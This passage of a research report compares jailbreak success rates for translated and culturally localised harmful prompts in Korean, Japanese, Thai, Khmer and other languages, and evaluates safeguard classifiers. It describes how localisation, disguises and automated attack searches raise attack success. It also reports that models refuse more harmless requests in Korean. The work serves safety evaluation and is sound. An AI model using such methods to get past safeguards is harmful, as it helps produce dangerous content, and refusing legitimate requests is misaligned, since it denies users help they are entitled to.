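Choi and colleagues used the CAGE pipeline for Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer, with 500 pairs of prompts in each language. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both the translated and the localised prompt in each pair. Experts in each language collected the local material and reviewed the localised prompts. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered the prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged the answers. Each table entry gives the ASR in per cent for the translated prompts, then for the localised ones.

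| Model | Korean | Japanese | Thai | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.0 → 51.8 | 37.6 → 44.7 | 38.5 → 49.3 | 59.8 → 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.2 → 30.6 | 17.8 → 23.0 | 24.4 → 33.5 | 62.7 → 69.6 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 25.4 → 35.8 | 35.4 → 46.4 | 58.9 → 68.2 | 68.2 → 70.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.6 → 34.4 | 12.8 → 21.0 | 22.0 → 40.2 | 15.6 → 34.2 |

Localisation raised the ASR in all 16 combinations, by 9.3 points on average. The increase was largest for Gemma, which had looked safest in all four languages when tested with translations. A developer who tested Gemma in Khmer with translations alone would have seen less than half the ASR that the localised prompts produced.

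Choi and colleagues give no margins of error, but the counts are enough for a rough estimate. The smallest gap is for EXAONE in Khmer, where 341 of the 500 translated prompts succeeded and 354 of the 500 localised ones did. If the two sets were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.682 \times 0.318}{500} + \frac{0.708 \times 0.292}{500}} \approx 0.029$$

or 2.9 points, which is more than the gap of 2.6. A 95% interval would run from about −3 to +8 points. Pairing the prompts by seed probably makes the true error smaller. If the localised version alone succeeded for 44 seeds and the translated version alone for 31, the standard error would be about $\sqrt{75}/500$, or 1.7 points. Even then, the gap could easily be due to chance.

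The other results are stronger. Even by the unpaired estimate, 14 of the 16 gaps are about two standard errors or more. The exceptions are EXAONE in Khmer and Llama in Korean.

All 16 comparisons favoured localisation. If localisation made no difference and the comparisons were independent, this would happen only once in 65,536 times, but they aren't independent because all four models answered the same 500 pairs in each language. Treating each language as a single coin toss gives a probability of 1 in 16, which is weak evidence, but this calculation leaves out the size of the gaps. The average gap was at least 7.9 points in every language, and its standard error would be only about three points even if the four models always succeeded and failed together, so chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern.

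A bias shared by all 16 comparisons could still explain some of the gap, and the pipeline may have introduced one. The translated prompts came straight from the seeds, whereas the localised prompts went through the step that adds missing elements. GPT-4.1 scored how many of the expected elements each prompt contained, from 0 to 5. In Japanese, the translations averaged 3.24 and the localised prompts 4.61. For toxic language in Japanese, the averages were 0.56 and 4.25. A prompt that contains almost no harmful request is unlikely to draw a harmful answer in any culture, so some of the gap probably comes from completing the request rather than localising it.

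Human adapters can run into a similar problem. For *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) had native speakers adapt a standard English test to African settings, and the adapted prompts drew the fewest refusals. But the researchers warn that the adapted prompts are richer than the originals, which contained few names to replace, and not directly equivalent to them.

GPT-4.1 also scored the prompts' cultural depth from 0 to 3. The translations averaged 0.17, and the localised prompts ranged from 1.40 in Thai to 2.51 in Khmer. This mainly confirms that the pipeline added local material as intended. Thai had the smallest increase in depth but the largest increase in ASR, although four languages are too few to establish a pattern.

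The gap was positive in 44 of the 48 combinations of language and harm category. Choi and colleagues see a different risk profile in each country. For example, the gap for illegal activities was 21.3 points in Korean, which they connect with deepfakes and rental fraud, but −9.2 points in Khmer. These profiles are less certain than the overall result. If the categories are equal in size, each combination has only about 42 pairs, so the standard error for a single model is around 10 points. Averaging over four models at most halves that, because they all answered the same prompts. The 48 gaps have a standard deviation of about 8 points, which is roughly what sampling error could produce if the true gain were the same everywhere. The four negative gaps could also be due to chance.

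Kim and colleagues had already found a gap in Korean. They dealt with part of the completeness problem by adding the missing elements to the English prompts before translating them directly. With 1,200 prompts per method, localisation raised the ASR from 28.2% to 43.8% for Llama 3.1, and by 5.5 to 11.2 points for three other models. They also had GPT-4.1 adapt the prompts from its own knowledge, without the Korean laws and news. That raised Llama's ASR only to 32.4%, and gave Gemma 2 a lower ASR than direct translation did. The Korean laws and news, or the detail that came with them, therefore seem to matter.

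Kim and colleagues compared generic and detailed prompts in both languages to test whether detail alone was responsible. Adding detail lowered Llama's ASR in English, from 16.7% to 8.6%, but raised it in Korean, from 32.4% to 43.8%. Kim and colleagues attribute the large difference between the detailed English and Korean prompts to Llama's lack of cultural knowledge. But those prompts differ in both language and setting, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. Lee and colleagues varied the two independently in *ROK-FORTRESS*.

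### Lower success in most comparisons

Neuwinger and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They tested seven open models, most of them larger than those in the Asian study, on HarmBench prompts in up to 60 languages and WildGuardMix prompts in up to 44. Each entry in the table gives the average ASR in per cent, first for translated prompts with generic fills and then for localised prompts. Apertus is a Swiss family of open models.

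| Model | HarmBench | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.4 → 0.1 | 0.3 → 0.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4 → 0.3 | 0.5 → 0.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.2 → 2.5 | 3.2 → 1.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 13.7 → 11.9 | 10.7 → 10.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.3 → 2.6 | 5.6 → 4.5 |
| Apertus 8B | 10.1 → 12.2 | 10.5 → 8.7 |
| Apertus 70B | 13.0 → 6.0 | 14.2 → 9.3 |

In a paired test across languages, localisation lowered the attack success rate for five of the seven models on HarmBench and for six on WildGuardMix. The averages in the table are harder to interpret because the translated and localised sets cover different requests. Nearly every template has a translated version, but only about a quarter have a localised one, because a local name had to fit. If models refuse the requests in those templates more readily, the localised average will be lower for that reason alone.

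Language choice alone does not explain the disagreement, since both studies include Korean and Thai. In Korean, localisation lowered Olmo's ASR on HarmBench from 15.4% to 8.9% and Gemma's from 5.3% to 1.3%, but in Thai it raised Apertus 8B's from 11.1% to 18.9%. The studies used different models, judges and seeds, and CAGE rewrites much more of each prompt.

Averages over dozens of languages also hide large differences among the less widely used ones. In Hausa, localisation raised the ASR for six of the seven models on HarmBench. Llama's rose from 11.0% to 19.9% and Apertus 8B's from 10.1% to 22.2%. In Amharic, localisation lowered the ASR for all seven, though only slightly in some cases. Both languages have far less digital text than Korean or German, so scarcity alone does not predict whether localisation will raise or lower the ASR. A developer working in a rare language can't safely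 infer the direction of the effect from an average over 60 languages.

### Different failures behind equal averages

Since localisation in MSafeTemp can also change the words around a local name, Neuwinger and colleagues ran another comparison in which they kept the wording fixed and changed only the fills. Generic and local fills then succeeded about equally often, but not on the same requests. The Jaccard overlap, which is the number of requests that fail in both versions divided by the number that fail in at least one, was between 0.40 and 0.45. In the earlier notation, it is

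$$J = \frac{a}{a+b+c}$$

For example, suppose each version succeeds on 60 of 200 requests, and 36 requests succeed in both. Then 84 requests succeed in at least one version, and the overlap is 36 out of 84, or 0.43. A developer who tested only with generic fills would miss 24 of those 84.

Neuwinger and colleagues found that, among failures that occurred in only one version of a prompt, about 45% occurred only in the version with local names. In a German example from the paper, a small Olmo model refused five generic versions of a request to encourage harassment, including one about a football referee. It complied when the prompt named a real extremist movement and referred to the target with a far-right term for naturalised citizens. The local version seems more serious, so this looks like a real gap in the model's ability to detect harmful requests.

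Other results in the same study suggest a less cultural explanation for much of the disagreement, because swapping one generic fill for another also changes which prompts succeed. For Apertus 70B on WildGuardMix, 14.4% of templates drew a harmful answer with their first fill, but 25.8% did with at least one of up to five fills. On HarmBench the figures were 12.3% and 29.9%. A test with one fill per template therefore misses about half of the templates that can draw a harmful answer. Templates that did so with only some of their fills produced between 60% and 100% of all unsafe answers, depending on the model and seed source.

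These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the failures from two generic fills would overlap. For Apertus 70B, 2.2% of the HarmBench templates failed with every fill and 27.7% failed with some. If each template had five fills, two picked at random would have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.2 to 0.4, or 0.4 to 0.6 for WildGuardMix. The comparison is loose because these estimates count templates in single languages, while the published overlap counts requests. Even so, the overlap of 0.40 to 0.45 between generic and local fills is not obviously lower than two generic fills would have. Local names do produce additional failures, but some of the benefit may come from trying again with different words.

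Paraphrasing had a similar effect on the WildGuardMix seeds. The paraphrased templates succeeded more often than the main translation for all seven models, by up to 3.7 points. Paraphrases of the HarmBench seeds generally did not. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing a short, direct request mostly repeats it, while paraphrasing a long disguise changes how the disguise works.

This also matters for the Asian study, which had only one prompt per seed in each version. With 500 seeds, that is enough to estimate an average, but it is a poor way to tell which requests a model handles safely, because a single success or refusal may depend on the specific name in the prompt.

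### How varied and natural the prompts are

The harmful slots in MSafeTemp contain more than 2.8 million distinct fills, about 70% of the total. That count treats the same name in two languages as two fills and counts different grammatical forms separately. When Neuwinger and colleagues merged most of those forms by cutting every word to its first five letters, the share fell to about 65%. No fill accounted for more than 1% of the harmful fills in any language, and variety did not differ significantly between high-resource and low-resource languages. The generator did reuse some names, such as Elena, which was the most common first name in the role-play prompts and appeared in 30 languages.

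Every harmful frame comes from one of 2,700 English seeds, so the dataset will not include attacks unlike any of those seeds, no matter how many fills the generator produces.

The local material, the part of the dataset that depends most on local knowledge, is also much less varied than the rest. The cards contain 19 to 68 names per language, and the 122,027 local fills made from WildGuardMix seeds use only about 2,300 distinct entries. In Swahili, five entries account for 77% of the local fills. A longer card might help, but for a language the generator knows poorly, it might also contain more mistakes that nobody on the team could spot.

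Neuwinger and colleagues asked native or fluent speakers with professional experience in AI safety or content moderation to rate a sample. They received 15 submissions covering 11 languages and a total of 600 judgements. Average ratings for naturalness and cultural fit were both above 4.4 out of 5. The raters accepted 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. They called 19% of the harmless labels wrong and were unsure about another 12%, often because a fictional or softened request still seemed harmful.

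The ratings are encouraging for the languages they cover, but ten of the 11 are European and the other is Chinese. Nobody rated Hausa, Amharic or Swahili. Even within Europe, German averaged 4.98 for naturalness and Greek only 3.38, and raters noted literal translations and unfamiliar institutions. Most languages had a single rater, and the two Ukrainian raters agreed on only 27 of 40 labels.

### Neither version is a real attack

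A machine wrote both versions in all these comparisons, so they can show which version succeeds more often but not which is closer to the success rate of real attacks. In Japanese, the average ASR was 25.9% for translated prompts and 33.8% for localised ones. These results are compatible with real attacks succeeding 20%, 30% or 50% of the time. At 20%, the translated prompts would give the closer estimate, and at 50%, the localised ones would. At 30%, the translated prompts would underestimate the rate by about as much as the localised ones would overestimate it.

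The higher score is therefore not necessarily the better estimate. A localised prompt may succeed because it resembles a real threat, or because a model has added details that no attacker would bother to write. Local speakers can judge whether a prompt sounds natural, but a natural prompt may still be one that nobody would send. To tell which version is the better stand-in, a team would need a third version of each request, written by a native speaker who knew the harmful aim but had not seen the other two.

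## The same attacks in English and Korean, adapted by experts

People rather than machines adapted the prompts in *ROK-FORTRESS*, and they changed the language and the setting separately.

### Four versions of one attack

Lee and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, collected 1,235 attacks in four areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence, crime and fraud, and leaks of military or infrastructure information. Expert red-teamers wrote 496 of them for the project. The other 739 came from FORTRESS, an earlier English test by Scale AI. Many of the attacks disguise the request with role-play, an emotional story or scrambled text. Each attack has a harmless counterpart and its own one to seven yes/no questions for scoring the model's answer.

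Of these attacks, 670 refer to the places, people or institutions of a particular country, and they exist in four versions. The invented umbrella request would become a prompt about the mayor of Chicago and another about the mayor of Seoul, each in English and Korean. The other 565 are neutral, so they exist only in English and Korean. That makes 3,810 prompts. The native Korean speakers who adapted them typically spent 10 to 25 minutes on a neutral task and 30 to 60 minutes on one with names to replace, so the whole adaptation took roughly 430 to 900 hours.

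The harm score is graded. Each question on the list asks whether the answer contains one particular piece of harmful content, and has a weight $w_i$ from 1 to 3 for how dangerous that content is. If $y_i$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the score for an answer is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

and a refusal scores 0. The model's harm score is the average of $r$ over all tasks, multiplied by 100. Suppose a list has six questions with weights 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 12. An answer containing one item of weight 3 and one of weight 1 scores 4/12, or 33 out of 100. The ASR would count the same answer as either a full success or a failure.

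The language effect is the English harm score minus the Korean harm score on the neutral tasks. The setting effect is the harm score with American names minus the score with Korean names, averaged over the two languages. Both are positive when the Korean version has a lower harm score.

### Less harm in Korean, with exceptions

Lee and colleagues found that, on average, writing the attack in Korean lowered the harm score by 10.2 points and changing its setting to Korea lowered it by 4.5. They had expected Korean details to get past safeguards built around Western ones. They tested 14 models: five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, five open models (including Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3), and four models from Korean companies.

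The 95% intervals are narrow, 9.3 to 11.1 for language and 3.8 to 5.2 for setting, but they describe the average over these 14 models. Individual models differ much more. Mistral Large 3 scored 28 points lower in Korean, while Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3 did not score lower on the neutral tasks. A Korean setting lowered the scores of all 14 models in English and of 11 in Korean. The largest setting effect, 12 points, was in K-EXAONE, a Korean model.

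Lee and colleagues also tested whether language and setting interact by subtracting the language effect in the Korean setting from the language effect in the American setting. The result would be zero if the effects of language and setting simply added up. It was 7.7 points for K-EXAONE, 7.0 for Kanana 2, another Korean model, and 5.6 for Llama 4 Maverick, so switching to Korean reduced harm less when the attack was already about Korea. Only the first two results remain significant after a correction for testing 14 models. The interaction may occur because the language and the names both mark a request as Korean, so the second cue adds little to the first, but the other two Korean models showed no such pattern. A summary by Lee and colleagues on Scale's website says the interaction occurs in "many models", which is more than these tests support.

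A developer who relied on the lower Korean average would also miss attacks that succeed only in Korean. Lee and colleagues examined 1,048 cases in which a model's behaviour changed with the language. In 711 of them the model complied in English and refused in Korean, but in 336 it did the reverse. Changing the setting had similarly mixed effects. Claude Opus 4.5 answered a weapons request about Dallas but refused the same request about Incheon, while Llama 4 Maverick refused to help with smuggling from Mexico to the United States but helped with smuggling from China to Korea.

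### Removing the disguise

To test how much the disguises mattered, Lee and colleagues reduced every attack to a plain request of one or two sentences. Google's Gemini 3 Pro shortened the attacks, a second pass checked the shortened versions, and people reviewed the results. Models complied with only 9.6% of these requests on average, and the average language effect fell to 0.9 points. The closed models still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points, while the five open models complied more often, by 6.0 points. Among the Korean models, HyperCLOVA X and Kanana 2 were safer in Korean, by 15.0 and 7.1 points, and the other two showed almost no difference.

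The fall from 10 points to 0.9 is less dramatic than it looks, because the 10 points measure a difference in harm scores and the 0.9 measures a difference in how often models complied at all. Models that comply with only about a tenth of requests also have little room for a 10-point drop. The published refusal rates allow a fairer comparison because they also show how often models complied with the full attacks. Positive numbers in the table mean that models were safer in Korean.

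| English minus Korean, in points | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Harm score, full attacks | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Compliance, full attacks | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Compliance, plain requests | 4.5 | −6.0 |

The middle row covers all 1,235 tasks, while the others cover only the neutral ones, so the rows are not perfectly comparable. Removing the disguise barely changed the language effect in closed models but moved it by about 9 points in open ones. The change of sign in the open models is the most informative result, because a lack of room to drop would not explain it.

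According to the paper's appendix, Gemini made the plain requests by shortening each version of an attack separately, so the English and Korean requests may differ in what they ask for. Human reviewers checked that each request kept its harmful aim, which limits this problem but doesn't rule it out.

### Attacks that lose their force

Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower scores in Korean. The first is that the attacks worked well in English because their writers had refined them repeatedly against American models (Gemini, GPT, Claude and Llama). An attack's success may have depended on a particular phrase, rhythm or cultural detail, which a translator can lose even while preserving the meaning of every sentence.

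Selection alone could produce some of this loss. Suppose a writer drafts 1,000 attacks, each with a 30% chance of getting past a model in any given wording, and keeps the 300 that succeed. If the model behaves consistently, those 300 will nearly always succeed again in the same words, but faithful rewordings in Korean or English will succeed only about 30% of the time. Better translation would not prevent this drop, because selection inflated the original English success rate.

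Trying an English paraphrase of each attack would test this explanation directly. If the paraphrases lost as much effectiveness as the Korean versions, the cause would be the fragile wording, not the language. Lee and colleagues did not run this test, so the evidence for the explanation is indirect.

The open models provide the best support for it. They complied with plain requests more often in Korean, so they were apparently not more cautious in Korean in general, yet the full attacks did less harm in Korean. The answers were also milder in Korean. When Lee and colleagues left out refusals, the average language effect was still 9.9 points and was significant for 12 of the 14 models.

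Models could also give milder answers in Korean because they are less capable in it, but this is unlikely to be the main reason. Korean companies built HyperCLOVA X and K-EXAONE to be good at Korean, yet on answers that were not refusals, the models scored 19.0 and 14.8 points lower, respectively, in Korean than in English. Lee and colleagues do mention concurrent work that attributes part of a similar pattern to weaker models' lack of ability.

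Other results fit this explanation less well. If writers tuned the attacks to particular models, the attacks should weaken those models' protection the most in English and lose the most effect on them when translated. Llama 4 Maverick's answers became much milder in Korean, by 17.4 points, but Gemini 3 Pro's did not, and the largest drop was in Mistral Large 3, which isn't one of the models the writers are said to have used. Models share many weaknesses, so an attack tuned on one may also work on others. The writers also had to switch models between prompts to avoid fitting the attacks to any single one.

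Disguised attacks sometimes succeed more often after translation. Neuwinger and colleagues found that translated versions of the WildGuardMix prompts, most of which are disguised, succeeded 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals against four of their seven models. Those translations also contained new harmful details, so language wasn't the only change. In a separate test, ready-made disguises from a public toolkit made localised requests more successful against Apertus and Llama but gave no clear advantage against Olmo or Qwen. Translation may therefore weaken only attacks that someone has polished in one language, although no experiment has directly compared polished and unpolished disguises.

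### Models that grow more cautious

The second explanation is that some models treat Korean as a sign of risk. Refusal rates support this, at least for closed models, which refused 61.2% of the attacks in English and 65.9% in Korean translation. They also refused more of the harmless twins, 7.0% in English and 11.3% in Korean. The increases are nearly equal (4.7 and 4.3 points), so these models refused more in Korean without getting noticeably better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

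The setting of a request also affects refusals. In English, moving the harmless requests to a Korean setting raised the closed models' refusal rate from 7.0% to 10.9%, almost as much as translation did. With both changes, it reached 14.7%, about double the original rate. The open models' rate rose from 4.6% to 7.9%. The writers deliberately made the harmless requests borderline, so the rates for everyday questions are probably lower, but someone asking a legitimate question about Korea in Korean would still face the most refusals.

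More refusals can explain only part of the lower harm score in Korean. A refusal scores zero, so the harm score is the share of attacks that a model answers multiplied by the average score of those answers. The closed models answered about 34% of the attacks in Korean, and their answers scored on average 5.3 points lower than in English. Milder answers account for roughly $0.34 \times 5.3 \approx 1.8$ points of their 4.0-point language effect, which leaves about 2 points for extra refusals. The open models answered about 74% of the attacks in Korean, and their answers scored about 13 points lower, so milder answers account for roughly 10 of their 13.7 points. This calculation is rough because it combines averages over slightly different tasks, but extra refusals can hardly be the main cause for the open models.

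In about a third of the cases where the English and Korean versions had different outcomes, a model recognised the trick in its visible reasoning but did not act on that in its answer. This was more common when the model complied in English and refused in Korean (37%) than when it did the reverse (21%). Lee and colleagues suggest that when models recognise a trick, they act on it more reliably in Korean. However, another language model classified the reasoning, and the comparison can't show what caused the difference.

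Lee and colleagues also checked whether their way of measuring harm caused the lower Korean scores. When people scored a sample of 97 tasks, all five models tested again did less harm in Korean, though only two of the differences were significant. Scores were also lower in Korean under a simpler rule that counts an answer as harmful if it contains any item on the list.

### What a low success rate can mean

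These results make it risky to use translated attacks to judge a model's safety in another language. A developer who ran the full attacks on the open models would conclude that Korean was safer than English, but would conclude the opposite after running plain requests. The low score for the translated attacks would reflect a weakness in the test, and a Korean speaker who refined an attack in Korean might succeed much more often.

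Translation quality also matters. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) links lower success rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu to poor translations that garbled the prompts, rather than to stronger safeguards.

One precaution is to drop the prompts whose meaning changed in translation and recalculate the results. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) does this for translations of 296 HarmBench requests. A strict audit of the lower-resource languages found that between 93.6% and 100% of the translations had kept their harmful intent. That is reassuring for plain requests like those in HarmBench, but a translated disguised attack could pass the same audit because it keeps its harmful intent, yet no longer persuade the model.

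Attacks can also have low success rates because the model doesn't engage with the request, as Choi and colleagues found in *XL-SafetyBench* for several models built for particular countries. Testing plain requests, full attacks and harmless versions of both would help a developer tell these cases apart. If plain requests succeed more often in the new language but full attacks succeed less often, the attacks have probably become weaker. If the model refuses more of everything, including the harmless versions, it is more cautious in that language. If its answers to harmless requests are also useless, it probably can't handle the language.

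### Why the Korean studies disagree

CAGE found that localising a prompt for Korea made it more successful, while *ROK-FORTRESS* found that a Korean setting made it less harmful. CAGE compared translated prompts with localised ones, both in Korean, so the matching comparison in *ROK-FORTRESS* is the setting effect among Korean-language prompts. That comparison excludes the 10-point language effect, so the two papers disagree less than their headline figures suggest.

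The published figures are enough to estimate the setting effect in Korean. The interaction term equals the setting effect in English minus the setting effect in Korean, and it averages 1.8 points over the 14 models. Since the overall setting effect is 4.5 points, the effect in Korean must be about 3.5 points. (The formula averages the setting effect over both languages, but the paper's text describes it as a comparison in English only, which would make the estimate 2.6 points.) So a Korean setting lowered the harm score for Korean prompts by about 3 points in *ROK-FORTRESS*, while localisation raised the ASR by 5.5 to 15.6 points in CAGE.

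The most convincing explanation is that Lee and colleagues replaced only the names, while Kim and colleagues built prompts around Korean laws, court cases and news. Replacing only the names isolates the effect of the setting but leaves out harms that exist only in Korea. On Kim and colleagues' scale for cultural depth, a prompt that merely swaps New York for Seoul gets one point out of three, the score for superficial local content.

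Kim and colleagues also tested something close to name replacement by putting hand-picked Korean names into fixed templates. The table shows the ASR for plain requests, in per cent.

| Model | Direct translation | Korean names in templates | Korean laws and news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2 | 31.9 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.6 | 16.6 | 25.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.6 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 11.9 | 13.9 | 23.1 |

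Local names changed the ASR by 0.6 points on average, while the full method raised it by nearly 11. The small effect of names agrees with the finding by Neuwinger and colleagues that attacks with local and generic names succeed about equally often when the wording stays the same. The templates were also more rigid than the other prompts, and the laws and news added extra detail, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of local knowledge. Still, two methods both called localisation can have very different effects on the same models.

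Disguises alone do not explain the conflict. Kim and colleagues also ran their prompts through AutoDAN and TAP, two automated attack methods that search for a disguise that works, and the localised prompts still succeeded more often than the translated ones in all eight combinations of method and model. But those methods built their disguises around prompts that were already in Korean, whereas the writers for *ROK-FORTRESS* refined theirs in English first. That difference in order might explain the conflict, but this is still conjecture. The plain requests in *ROK-FORTRESS* could help to settle it, but for those requests Lee and colleagues report only the average effect of the language, not of the setting.

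The types of harm covered are a weaker explanation. The attacks in *ROK-FORTRESS* concern security and serious crime, while CAGE also covers insults, prejudice and bad medical or financial advice. Within *ROK-FORTRESS*, however, both effects were positive in all four areas. In a smaller trial of CAGE in Khmer, localisation raised Gemma 3's ASR in the categories that overlap with *ROK-FORTRESS* too (illegal activities, violence and security threats). Those results are imprecise because each category had only about 50 prompts, and they come from a different language.

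The effect of model size is harder to judge. Kim and colleagues ran their main comparison on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than most of those in *ROK-FORTRESS*. Lee and colleagues repeated MultiJail, an older test of translated attacks, on 13 recent models, including two from the CAGE comparison, Llama 3.1 8B and EXAONE 3.5 7.8B. These two gave unsafe answers 17.4 and 9.4 percentage points more often, respectively, in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. For most of the larger models, the gap was under 3 points.

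However, that test measured the effect of translation, not localisation. Kim and colleagues found no consistent relationship between size and safety among models of 2 to 32 billion parameters. In Khmer, localisation raised the ASR of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in all 12 categories, so the gain evidently persists at that size. It might disappear in the much larger models or in those with more recent safety training, but this is a guess, because the two studies had no models in common.

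Lee and colleagues tested the difference in scoring more directly than the other differences, and they still found the language effect with a simpler yes/no rule. Their result doesn't show whether the increase in CAGE would remain under graded scoring, because a detailed prompt might produce more answers that count as harmful without producing answers that are more dangerous.

One experiment could separate most of these explanations by running the translated and localised prompts from CAGE on the models from *ROK-FORTRESS*, and the Korean prompts from *ROK-FORTRESS* on the smaller models from CAGE. If the direction of the effect depended on the prompts, the cause would be how the teams made them. If it depended on the models, the cause would be their size or safety training. Much of the material is already available, since Kim and colleagues share their Korean prompts with researchers on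 request and Lee and colleagues have published 791 of their 1,235 tasks.

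## Tests written or reworked by native speakers

The Korean experts started from existing English attacks. Native speakers can also write prompts from scratch, which lets a test include harms that no English collection contains. Few teams have done this on a large scale, and hardly any have compared the results with those from translations of similar prompts.

### Three sets of prompts from Southeast Asia

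*SEA-SafeguardBench*, by Tasawong and colleagues, comes closest to answering this report's question. It tests safeguard models in English and seven regional languages: Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese. Its three sets of prompts include a general set and a natively written set. For the general set, 600 prompts from three English collections were machine-translated, and speakers of each language corrected the translations. For the natively written set, annotators wrote a harmless and a harmful prompt about each local topic, both in English and in their own language.

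The team listed 120 things per country that people there are not supposed to do, drawing partly on the internet and partly on the annotators' local knowledge. A model wrote the English prompts for this norm set by putting these acts into three templates, which ask for content encouraging the act, for instructions, or for content presenting it as the right thing to do. Professional translators then translated the prompts into the regional languages.

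The table gives the average AUPRC over the 20 models and four commercial moderation services in the main results.

| Set | Harmful prompts | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, translated | 58% | 87.9 | 82.5 |
| Natively written | 50% | 94.5 | 88.4 |
| Local norms | 22% | 51.7 | 46.1 |

Safeguards scored 5 to 6 points lower in regional languages than in English on every set. Annotators wrote both versions of the natively written set themselves, so bad translation can't explain the drop there. The drop on the general set was about the same, so the corrected translations gave a roughly accurate estimate of how much worse safeguards are in these languages.

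The translated prompts also gave a fair idea of which safeguards lose the most. Across the 24 systems, the correlation between the loss on the general set and the loss on the natively written set is about 0.7. But the translated prompts badly underestimated the loss for some systems. X-Guard, a safeguard built for many languages, lost 3 points on the translated prompts and 11 on the natively written ones, and the small chat model Llama 3.2 3B lost 2 and 16. A developer who used translations to choose a safeguard would avoid most of the poor ones but could still pick one that does much worse on natively written prompts.

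This is some of the better evidence for translated tests. It applies to translations that fluent speakers have corrected, and to classifiers, which only have to recognise a harmful request, not answer it.

### Why the natively written prompts look easy

Most safeguards scored higher on the natively written prompts than on the general ones. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that local landmarks, festivals and public figures do little to impair a safeguard when the prompt's intent is clear. This holds for how safeguards rank prompts, which is what AUPRC measures. But a safeguard in use also needs a threshold, and the results differ when one is applied.

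The paper's appendix lists each safeguard's false-alarm rate and F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) at the default threshold. Together, these are enough to calculate how many of the harmful prompts each safeguard caught. The results for three safeguards on English prompts follow.

| Safeguard | Harmful caught, general | Harmful caught, native | Harmless flagged, general | Harmless flagged, native |
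|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79% | 60% | 12% | 0.1% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 8B | 93% | 82% | 34% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97% | 88% | 44% | 3.2% |

All three missed more of the harmful prompts when native speakers had written them. The AUPRC rose anyway because false alarms almost disappeared. The annotation guidelines called for a harmless prompt that treated the subject respectfully, so the harmless half of the set is probably much more plainly harmless, and therefore easier to classify, than the borderline material in the English collections.

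The misses were worst for Thailand, where Llama Guard caught only about a third of the harmful prompts, even though they were in English. Its AUPRC on the same prompts was 93, so it usually scored harmful prompts higher than harmless ones, but most of those scores were below the threshold for flagging a prompt. Lowering the threshold would catch many of the missed prompts, and the team found that two safeguards, Llama Guard 3 8B and ShieldGemma 9B, had their best F1 at a threshold of around 0.1, not the usual 0.5. But a developer who set the threshold using only translated prompts would probably set it too high for prompts like these.

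The team also gave the prompts to 11 chat models and measured how often the answers were unsafe. In English, on average, about 4% of the answers to the general set were unsafe, compared with 12% for the natively written set. In the regional languages the figures were 6% and 19%. However, Llama Guard 3 judged the answers to the general set, while PolyGuard judged the English answers to the native set and Gemma 3 27B judged the regional ones. The team's error analysis found that Llama Guard misses too many unsafe answers and Gemma flags too many safe ones, so some of the threefold difference may come from the judges. If translated prompts do draw only a third as many unsafe answers as native ones, they are a poor substitute for testing chat models.

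### How much of the drop comes from local norms

Safeguards scored about 36 points lower on the norm set than on the general set, in both English and the regional languages. Tasawong and colleagues attribute this to a lack of knowledge about local taboos. But the sets also differ in their share of harmful prompts, and AUPRC falls with that share even if a safeguard is equally good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

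The share is low because the benchmark counts prompts labelled "sensitive" as safe, since existing safeguards have no such category. Four annotators judged each item in the norm set as safe, sensitive or harmful, and an item with no clear majority became sensitive. For example, criticising the Thai royal family is legal but offends some people, whereas insulting it is a crime. Just over half of the prompts ended up as sensitive.

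Suppose a safeguard catches 80% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. In a test with 500 of each, it flags 400 harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones, so its precision is 400 out of 450, or 89%. In a test with 220 harmful and 780 harmless prompts, it flags 176 and 78, and its precision is 69%. The safeguard is the same, but its precision has dropped by 20 points. In general,

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false-alarm rate}} \times \frac{\text{harmful prompts}}{\text{harmless prompts}}$$

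AUPRC is an average of precision over all levels of recall, so this formula also gives a rough idea of how far it should fall. The calculation has to go country by country, because 170 of the 430 norm prompts for the Philippines are harmful but only 16 of the 430 for Myanmar. A safeguard that handled the norm prompts exactly as well as the general ones would score at least 56 in English, compared with 88 on the general set. The actual average was 52. The different mix of prompts could therefore explain as much as 32 of the 36 points. (It may explain a good deal less, since treating an average of precisions as a single precision exaggerates the fall.)

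The natively written set is a better comparison because it also covers local matters. The same calculation, starting from that set's average of 94.5, gives at least 78. The mix therefore explains at most 17 of the 43 points between the two sets, so the norm prompts themselves are harder.

Tasawong and colleagues also report results without the sensitive items, whose removal brings the share of harmful prompts to 47%. Across the 22 systems in that comparison, the average on the norm set rises from 50.9 to 80.3 in English and from 44.1 to 71.3 in the regional languages. The same systems averaged 94.3 and 87.7 on the natively written set, so the gap between the two sets shrinks to 14 points in English and 16 in the regional languages. Much of the remaining gap comes from Myanmar, which has only eight harmful norm prompts per language. Without Myanmar, the gap is about 9 points in English and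 11 in the regional languages.

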